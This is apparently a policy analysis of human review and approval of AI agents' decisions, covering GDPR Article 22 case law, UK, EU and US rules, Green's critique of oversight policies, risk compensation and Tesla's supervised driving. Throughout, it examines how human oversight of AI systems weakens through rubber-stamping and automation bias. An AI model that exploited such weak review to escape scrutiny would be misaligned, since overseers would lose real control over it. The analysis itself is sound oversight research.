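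Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a year and would spend €60,000 a year following the rules for automated ones. An employee who costs €40 an hour could glance at each decision for 30 seconds, for about €3,300 a year, or study each for ten minutes, for about €66,700. If any signature counts as human involvement, the lender saves more than €56,000 a year by adding a reviewer who may catch nothing, but if only the ten-minute review counts, following the rules is cheaper. The exemption therefore speeds up adoption most when the law requires very little review.

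No published study appears to count how many companies have added reviewers for this reason. The laws create the incentive, but its effect on adoption is unknown.

### The word "solely" in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would cover an agent that refuses loans but probably not one that refuses a $60 refund. A company may fully automate significant decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The law firm Matheson explains that safeguards then apply, including the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

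Article 22 does not apply if an employee makes the decision with an agent's advice. For the decision to count as the employee's, EU regulators' guidelines require human involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), added in 2019 that reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation and should not routinely apply it.

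A manager who signs 500 decisions in an hour has the authority to change them, but about seven seconds per decision is too little time to consider any of them properly. If the decisions were loan refusals, a regulator could treat all 500 as solely automated.

Under the UK regulator's 2019 advice, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019) describes it, decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement alone would not be enough. A company that relies on its reviewers to avoid this classification therefore needs records of what they did.

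### Uber's reviewers and SCHUFA's scores

Uber lacked such evidence when four drivers challenged it for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Their instructions were to consider other facts as well as the software's information. According to the law firm De Clercq, a district court had accepted in 2021 that a specialised team investigated first.

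The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says that in three drivers' cases, Uber did not show how its employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. The court found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where one of the drivers' legal advisers works. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing their account, which made real human involvement plausible.

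So approval by two employees was not enough, but a conversation with the driver was. An interview is evidence that somebody considered the individual case, but it delays the decision and takes far more work than a click.

In linked rulings, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about automated processes. Ola had to give drivers access to data including their fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Ola's explanation had to be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision. Uber later incurred €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound, an EU agency.

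Genuine human review can also remove this right to an explanation. Metikoš notes that the Amsterdam court limited the right to solely automated decisions, whereas Austria's data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. If an employee relies on an agent's score to refuse a loan, the applicant still has reason to ask how the agent calculated it.

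The EU's highest court closed another way around the stricter rules in its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the scores to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, both companies might avoid responsibility under Article 22, since one only calculates the score and the other only follows it.

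A provider whose agent scores loan applicants could therefore be making automated decisions even if its customer has people sign the refusals. The court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". In the case before it, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so a bank that often departed from the score would have a stronger argument that it did not draw strongly on it.

Companies can face large fines for having no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mostly for a different practice from the one in the 2023 case. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention".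 The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber says that it never automated permanent removals and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If a 15-minute review costs €10, the fine would have paid for more than 82 million reviews. Other companies now have a strong reason to have a person review such decisions before they take effect. But because the regulator found no human involvement, the case does not show how much involvement would have been enough.

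### Reforms in the UK and the EU

The UK has weakened the incentive to add a human reviewer. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that, from 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on significant automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the regulator's older test into statute.

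A UK lender can now let an agent decide most loans alone and offer a human review to those who ask. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this later review "human intervention" and distinguishes it from the "human involvement" that takes a decision outside the rules. If 3% of the hypothetical lender's 10,000 applicants asked for a ten-minute review, the reviews would cost about €2,000 a year, compared with €66,700 for reviewing every application. Agents may spread under this law because companies need fewer approvals, but applicants who don't know to ask for a review won't get one.

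The reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, according to the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. Its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), warns that a company that misidentifies the decision can also be wrong about whether a person was involved at the right point. For example, if an agent rejects 500 of 600 job applicants and a recruiter studies the other 100, the recruiter has had no part in the 500 rejections. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that designing the agent does not count as involvement either, because the designers do their work before there are any applicants to consider.

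Companies do not yet apply the test consistently. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) refers to evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) said the regulator's guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming.

The European Commission proposed a similar move away from prohibition in its November 2025 package of digital reforms. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. A draft compromise among member states then removed the proposed change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states were still negotiating in May, when they received a third version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 22 and its case law continue to apply until the EU adopts an amendment.

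### An agent that ranks benefit claims

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems from the high-risk category even though Annex III lists their use, provided they pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. But a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or reliability.

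The high-risk list includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The table applies the exemption to an invented office with 1,000 disability claims, where a caseworker makes every final decision.

| What the agent does | Likely result under Article 6(3) |
|---|---|
| Converts scanned forms into a standard layout | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Improves the wording of a caseworker's finished letter | Exempt, as an improvement to completed human work |
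| Flags decisions that depart from an office's usual pattern, for a person to check | Exempt, if it does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review |
| Translates and indexes medical records | Exempt, as preparation for an assessment |
| Ranks claimants by how likely they are to qualify | High-risk, because it profiles them |

The ranking agent evaluates each claimant's health and finances, so it stays high-risk under the AI Act even if its work looks preparatory and a caseworker reads the files carefully afterwards. That careful review could take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which depends on what the person contributes. The office would then avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions but would still have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules, including the oversight duties linked to Article 14.

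Article 6(3) therefore gives providers more reason to build narrower agents than to add reviewers. An agent that lists claims by the date they arrived would avoid profiling, though it would save caseworkers less time. The exemption's weakness is that providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their assessment, but a provider might describe a ranking by likely eligibility as "sorting" until an authority checks. Any claim about the exemption's effect on sales is still a prediction, because the high-risk duties have not yet begun.

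### Three American definitions

California's privacy regulations come closest to giving companies a full exemption for human review. They define automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions, such as hiring and lending, must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

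In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader AI law with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions. Under a 2016 federal law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Rule | What it requires of the human role | What that changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | The reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | The system falls outside the definition |
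| Colorado's law | A trained reviewer with authority considers the primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output, and does not default to it | The company meets its duty to offer a review after an adverse decision |
| The FDA's rule on clinical software | The software is intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, without relying primarily on them | The software is not a medical device, if it also meets the other criteria |

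If a recruiter studies every application, a hiring agent could fall outside California's rules. The agent would probably still be covered in Colorado, because ranking or scoring applicants can materially influence the outcome even when a person decides. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado does not automatically exclude systems subject to human review, though a company might argue that its system had no material influence because a reviewer judged every case independently. Colorado excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, without producing a score or recommendation that affects the result.

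Rejected applicants in Colorado can request human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may let companies refuse when they receive many requests. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but two law firms see possible delays. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) cites rules that the state's attorney general must finish first, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cites a legal challenge by x.AI.

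The FDA's test concerns the software's intended use, not what clinicians actually do. An agent that recommends an antibiotic and shows the patient's records and the treatment guideline behind the choice could therefore stay outside device regulation even if the doctor never opens the explanation. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. In guidance issued in 2022, the FDA also excluded software for time-critical decisions, because a clinician would not have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency loosened other parts of that guidance in January 2026, when it said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate.

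The FDA's exemption can speed up adoption even if no reviewer spends any time checking the software's output. A provider avoids the cost and delay of clearance by designing the software to show the basis for its recommendations. Clinicians may benefit from these explanations, but the provider doesn't have to measure whether the explanations help clinicians catch more errors.

### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

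New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge whether their own human involvement takes a hiring tool outside the law. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces the employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

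A small change in weighting can remove the duty. If an employer gives an agent's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and work experience 25%, the law covers the agent. If the employer changes those weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law no longer covers it, even though the agent may still determine many of the results. Employers rarely write these weights down, so an outsider would struggle to prove which ones a recruiter used.

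In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not calculate how many employers had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might use no automated tool, might use one outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring its duties. They attribute this uncertainty to employers' discretion to decide whether their systems are in scope.

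In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department enforcing the law on automated hiring tools had received only two complaints about them in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. So some of the missing audits are probably due to weak enforcement rather than employers using human review to stay outside the law.

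Neither investigation measured how many employers adopted hiring tools because they could avoid the audit. To estimate that, researchers would need employers' records of which tools they used and how recruiters weighed the scores, before and after enforcement began.

### When a reviewer deserves an exemption

The best defence of these exemptions is that a real human decision reduces the risk the rule was written for. Article 22 protects people from decisions that nobody has considered individually. If a caseworker reads a disability claim, speaks to the claimant and reaches an independent conclusion, banning or restricting the decision because the caseworker used software would add little protection. An exemption also gives companies a reason to keep real authority in human hands, which a rule covering every use of software would not.

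The defence is weaker when the rule guards against something a reviewer can't see. Suppose a hiring agent shortlists 30% of men but only 21% of similarly qualified women. A bias audit would reveal the gap by comparing thousands of results, while a recruiter reading one application at a time could easily miss it. Even careful review of every application is therefore a poor reason to drop the audit. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals made every hiring and lending decision themselves, yet a biased AI changed their choices.

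To justify an exemption, a company should be able to show that reviewers change outcomes when the agent is wrong. Training certificates and signatures can show only that someone could have done so. Colorado's law requires companies to keep records for at least three years, but the examples it lists are version numbers, change logs and records of steps to reduce risks. Evidence of actual review would include which documents the reviewer opened, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. Even these records can mislead, because a reviewer can open every document and still defer to the agent.

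A blind comparison would be more convincing. The benefits office could take 200 claims that its agent recommended refusing and give them to caseworkers who cannot see the recommendation. Suppose they approve 20. If the office's ordinary reviewers had approved 15 of those 20, they would be correcting the agent. If they had approved only one, their review would be close to symbolic, however long it took. A second blind group should judge the same claims to show how much caseworkers normally disagree with each other.

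At half an hour per claim, two blind groups would need 200 hours. An office that decides tens of thousands of claims a year could spare that time, but a small employer might find it cheaper to follow the stricter rule.

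## Whether approval leads to riskier use

A company that adds a reviewer may use its agent more, or for more dangerous work, than it otherwise would. If the reviewer catches few harmful actions, this added use could cause more harm than the review prevents. The evidence for this comes mainly from government algorithms and partly automated cars. No published study appears to have shown the effect for AI agents.

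### Green's argument about government algorithms

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that such policies can do more harm than good:

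1. People cannot reliably do the oversight that the policies ask of them.
2. Officials and the public still treat a flawed system as acceptable because a person oversees it.
3. When the system does harm, the blame falls on that person instead of on the leaders and vendors who chose the system.
4. The policies therefore help agencies adopt flawed systems without protecting anyone from them.

For the first premise, Green cites the laboratory research on automation bias and evidence from real work. Police in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

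The premise describes how reviewers typically perform, and some people do better. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Yan's participants refused 60% of an assistant's overreach when they had to approve every action.

The main example for the second premise is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since there is no reason to use the tool unless it changes some sentences, and changing them exposes defendants to the errors that worried the court. The case is good evidence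 that human discretion made a court more willing to allow a flawed tool, but it doesn't show how many agencies would have gone without such tools if they had no promise of human oversight.

The third premise rests partly on a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on an incorrect facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers came close to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though they could have investigated more carefully.

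Green also has an objection that applies even when reviewers succeed. If officers caught every false match, critics would find it harder to argue against police facial recognition, which Green opposes as surveillance even when it is accurate. Someone who accepts accurate facial recognition can agree with Green about weak reviewers and still reject this objection.

### Proving that oversight works before adoption

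Green proposes that a government agency be required to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions, but does not propose removing human reviewers. The agency would first consider whether the use is too harmful for any agency to attempt. It would then assess how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no role in a decision that needs a lot of discretion.

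If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people can oversee the system effectively. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking overrides. A blind comparison of caseworkers' decisions could meet part of this requirement, but a benefits office would have to run it before using the agent on real claims.

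The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must publish reports on how they would use a technology and what effects it would have, and the City Council then decides whether to allow it.

The proposal would slow adoption more than an ordinary approval requirement, especially for a small agency that cannot run its own experiments. If the algorithm makes better decisions than the staff, the delay would also mean worse decisions in the meantime. But the proposal would require agencies to test how people and an algorithm work together before deployment, which none of the 41 policies did.

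### How much extra use would cancel the benefit

Approval can prevent a share of harmful actions and still increase their total number. Suppose the average action does the same harm before review whether or not the agent needs approval. Approval then raises total harm when:

actions with approval ÷ actions without approval > 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Total harm rises if use is more than | Growth in use |
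|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as high | 5% |
| 13.6% | 1.16 times as high | 16% |
| 60% | 2.5 times as high | 150% |
| 90% | 10 times as high | 900% |

If a shop began requiring approval for its agent's refunds and the agent went from 1,000 refunds a month to 1,200, reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would let through more mistaken refunds than the shop had before. If reviewers caught 90% of the mistakes, the agent would have to exceed 10,000 refunds a month for that to happen.

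The forecasting experiments give a rough idea of whether 16% growth is realistic. In the online experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust a model raised the share who chose it by almost half. If agents' work grew that much, harm would rise unless reviewers caught at least a third of harmful actions. In the Swiss experiment by Sele and Chugunova, the share rose by only about 11%. With that much growth, catching 13.6% of harmful actions would be enough to keep harm from rising. Both experiments measured how many people chose a model, not how much work they gave it.

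Extra use can be worthwhile even if it raises total harm, because it also brings benefits that the formula leaves out. Suppose the shop's agent issues 1,000 refunds a month without approval, saving $4 of staff time on each, and 1% are mistakes that cost $60 each. The shop gains $3,400 after $600 in losses. With approval, which costs $0.50 per refund and catches 13.6% of mistakes, the owner lets the agent handle 2,000 refunds. Losses rise to about $1,040, but the shop's net gain rises to about $5,960. If employees also make mistakes when they issue refunds by hand, the increase in losses is smaller.

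This calculation would change if the losses fell on someone else. A landlord who uses an agent to reject tenants gets the savings, while the people it wrongly rejects bear most of the harm.

The formula also assumes that the agent keeps doing the same kind of work. If the shop used to limit its agent to $60 refunds but now allows $900 refunds because an employee approves them, each mistake costs 15 times as much. Even if the employee caught 90% of the mistakes, the shop would lose 1.5 times as much as before on the same number of refunds. The size of the refunds can therefore affect losses more than their number.

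*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, gives an extreme version of this argument. Chalk helps a climber get higher, but if the climber is going to fall anyway, it makes the fall worse. Similarly, a reviewer who catches an agent's small mistakes might encourage a firm to keep extending the agent's authority until it makes a disastrous one. The argument holds only if safety measures merely postpone a serious failure. If the firm uses the extra time to fix the agent, the failure may never happen.

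Finally, the catch rate may fall as use grows. Reviewers get tired, and the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises the concern that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. A firm could then pass the break-even point without adding any work, because its reviewers had become worse at reviewing.

### Risk compensation

Economists and psychologists have long studied whether people take more risks when they feel safer, a response called risk compensation. The best-known work is a 1975 paper by Sam Peltzman on US rules that made carmakers install safety features such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the features. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, largely because protected drivers drove less carefully. Some of the data suggested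 that deaths among car occupants fell while deaths among pedestrians rose.

Later researchers have disputed how large the effect is. In a 2003 study of US laws requiring seat belt use, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced deaths overall and found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more dangerously. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a 2000 review by James Hedlund concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others.

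Hedlund named four factors that influence whether people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks: how visible the measure is, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. Approval looks likely to encourage risk-taking on all four, because a manager sees the approval prompts, expects them to prevent mistakes, saves money by delegating more, and decides how much to delegate.

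Risk compensation has to be very strong before a safety measure does net harm. If approval prevents 60% of an agent's harm and the firm responds by using the agent twice as much, total harm still falls by a fifth. Even Peltzman found mainly that drivers had cancelled the benefit of safety rules, not that the rules had increased deaths. Net harm is more likely when people have a lot of confidence in a weak reviewer, because a little extra use is enough to cancel a small benefit.

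### Supervised and driverless cars

Cars offer the best large-scale comparison between systems with and without a human supervisor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

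The supervising driver monitors the car and does not approve each action, since a car at 60 mph cannot wait for permission to brake. The comparison is still useful because regulators treat the two kinds of car so differently. California's rules show the contrast:

| | Car with a supervising driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| State permission | No autonomous vehicle permit | Permits for testing and deployment, and another to carry paying passengers |
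| Financial cover | Ordinary car insurance | $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee |
| Remote support | None required | A communication link with the car, and a plan for dealing with police and emergency services |
| Crash reports to federal regulators | Serious crashes | Serious crashes, and minor ones above a damage threshold |

These rules can make a human driver valuable to a company even when the software does most of the driving. In 2025, Tesla launched a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with employees at the wheel supervising FSD, because it did not have California's permits for driverless rides.

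Supervised cars are also far more common. Tesla reported 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in mid-2026, up 56% in a year, while Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars at the start of 2026. Drivers had covered more than six billion miles with FSD by October 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, about a fiftieth of the FSD total.

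Lighter regulation probably explains only part of this gap. For years Texas let companies run driverless cars without a state permit, yet supervised Teslas still vastly outnumbered driverless cars there. A company can sell an imperfect system to millions of people if a driver is there to correct it, whereas a driverless car has to handle nearly everything itself. The driver's presence therefore seems to enable wide use mostly by making up for the software's weaknesses. A firm might give the same reason for requiring approval of an agent's actions.

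Drivers often do a poor job of monitoring cars that partly drive themselves. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month. Those whose cars could keep themselves in lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone, at the end of the month as at the start. The study was small, but this decline in attention resembles what happens to people who answer many approval prompts.

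In 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, finished a review of 956 crashes involving Tesla's older Autopilot system. In 211 of them, the car hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The regulator also found 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. It thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to expect too much of the system. These crashes show how supervision fails, but estimating how often it fails would also require the number of miles driven.

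They also don't show whether drivers would have had more crashes without the system. In 2024, IIHS researchers who compared insurance claims and crashes found little evidence that partial automation on Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes, but no clear increase either. If that holds for other systems, drivers have caused roughly as much harm with partial automation as they would have by driving themselves. FSD mostly replaces miles that people would have driven anyway, so more use of it need not mean more crashes. But an agent that sends ten times as many emails as the staff ever did could make more mistakes in total, even if it makes no more per email.

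Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The company has an interest in this result, and it chose where its cars would drive. But if the figure is even roughly right, the strictly regulated system became safer than a human driver, while the lightly regulated one spread without clear evidence of a safety benefit. This is partly what Green's argument would predict, but it doesn't show that supervision increased total harm.

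### The Benavides verdict

A fatal crash involving a supervising driver led to a large verdict against Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

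In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek reports that McGee felt able to reach for the phone because he believed Autopilot would prevent such a crash, which is one case of risk compensation. However, Tesla argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, so the crash is an imperfect example of a system failing under supervision.

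In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

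Tesla's supporters dispute the jury's verdict against the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, says the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

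If the verdict stands, it will weaken companies' incentive to rely on inattentive supervisors, because Tesla would pay heavily even though the driver was two-thirds responsible for the crash. But the award came more than six years after the crash, and by then a very large number of cars already had supervised driving.

### What is known about agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides the closest evidence on agents. About 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers mostly chose these habits and settings for themselves.

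Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully. A comparison of autonomy in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning, with approval of seven kinds of action showed this pattern in 48 of the 77 combinations. For six of the seven kinds of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. Developers therefore seem to review actions least carefully where they delegate the most, and sometimes where mistakes are most serious.

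The same survey gives less support to the idea that approval causes people to delegate more. If it did, developers who required approval should have given their agents more autonomy. Wu, Wermke and colleagues tested 110 combinations of work and safeguards and found no significant relationship in any of them. This doesn't rule out risk compensation, because cautious developers may both require approval and delegate little, which could hide the effect. They also surveyed developers only once, so they could not show whether anyone delegated more after turning approval on.

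Asked what would make them grant more autonomy, developers gave 175 usable answers, of which 34% mentioned limits such as permissions, approval checkpoints and protection for sensitive data, and 66% mentioned reliability. Some developers evidently think that controls would make them delegate more, but people's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence, and the 34% includes answers about controls other than approval.

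Some agent developers also associate approval with high stakes. Seven of the 35 participants interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) said they limited their agents' autonomy through steps such as having users confirm or revise actions. These steps were especially vital in high-stakes operations. Approval may have made developers willing to use agents for that work, or they may have added approval to work they would have given agents anyway.

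The claim that approval increases total harm from agents therefore rests mainly on analogy. A randomised trial of refund agents with and without required approval could test it directly, if the provider also recorded the spending limit each owner set. If owners with required approval set much higher limits, they are compensating for it by taking more risk. If they also lose more in total, approval has caused more harm than it prevented.

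### Reasons to accept imperfect supervision

Supporters of supervised use argue that it produces the experience needed to make agents safer, so some extra harm now could be worth accepting if it prevents more harm later. FSD's billions of supervised miles are an example of the data a company can collect this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

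The value of approval data depends on whether reviewers notice mistakes. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and reviewers refuse 13.6% of those and none of the others. The records would show that reviewers refused about 0.14% of all actions. A firm that treated this as the error rate would think harmful actions were about one-seventh as common as they are, and might stop requiring approval too soon. Carefully checking a random sample of actions would give a better estimate, as would recording which approved actions later caused problems.

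Weak review is better than none if the firm would use its agent the same way without it, since a reviewer who catches even 5% of harmful actions prevents some damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers human involvement important where mistakes can do significant harm, such as in finance and health care, but warns that it is often impractical and prone to automation bias. Weak review becomes a problem when it leads a firm to expand the agent's work or drop a stronger safeguard. A shop that removed a $100 limit on refunds because an employee now approves them could easily end up worse off.

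If most firms are determined to use agents, making human approval unavailable or discrediting it could also lead them to deploy agents with no supervision. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety risks grow as people cede more control to an agent.

The strength of this reply depends on how many firms would use agents without approval. Suppose 100 similar firms use agents with approval, and their reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions. Approval then reduces total harm only if more than about 86 of those firms would otherwise have used the same agents unsupervised, because 100 × 0.864 = 86.4. If 90 would have, approval reduces harm by 4%, but if only 40 would have, it more than doubles harm. If reviewers caught 90% of harmful actions, the threshold would be ten firms, so approval would reduce harm even if most of the firms used agents only because they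 had a reviewer.

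## Alternatives to approving every action

A firm can supervise an agent without approving its every action. It can require approval only when a mistake would do serious harm, approve a plan in advance, have a model review actions, monitor the agent, limit the damage it can do, or phase out approval as the agent proves reliable. Most of these take far less staff time than approving everything, so they should slow adoption less. It is less clear how much harm they prevent, because few studies have compared them. Most of the evidence concerns company policies and product defaults, but Utah's state government set the approval rules for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

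### Approval for costly or irreversible actions

Suppose 5% of the shop's 400 daily refund requests are for more than $100. If an employee has to approve only those and spends two minutes on each, the work takes 40 minutes a day, compared with more than three hours for approving every refund. The employee also has time to open the order record for the refunds where a mistake would cost the most.

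A firm could instead require approval only for actions it can't undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would ask for approval fewer than twice an hour. But nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes. The refund agent's payments and emails are both hard to reverse, so a threshold based on the payment amount suits it better.

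Some users of coding agents still require human approval for actions that affect other people or live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro who built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. A manager at Garner Health set Claude Code's automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these customer stories to promote the reviewer, so they are better evidence of where users keep approval than of how well the reviewer works.

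Any rule that sorts actions one at a time can miss harmless steps that add up to a harmful result. Ten refunds of $90 to the same customer cost the shop $900 without reaching the $100 threshold. A running total for each customer would solve that problem, but information is harder to track this way. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, for example, sending a file to an auditor would have leaked raw invoice data, which was apparent only from the file's history.

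The same researchers built a system that keeps this history by recording which sources went into each file. A file made from private data stays labeled as private when the agent copies or edits it. Before an action with outside effects, the system compares the file's history with the user's instructions and blocks the action if the two conflict or the record is incomplete. In the researchers' own tests, it detected 89% of 120 violations. For one agent, it cut the share of tests that ended in harm from 43% to 5%, but blocked a little more legitimate work. The system can't follow data through tools it doesn't record, and it needs clear instructions from the user.

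### Approval of a plan

A plan can show the combined effect of many steps before the agent takes any of them. Suppose a manufacturer recalls kettles the shop sold, and the agent proposes to refund 300 customers $60 each, or $18,000 in total. A manager could check the list and the total in ten minutes, while approving 300 refunds separately would take two and a half hours. For ordinary complaints, approving plans would save almost no time, because each complaint would need its own plan.

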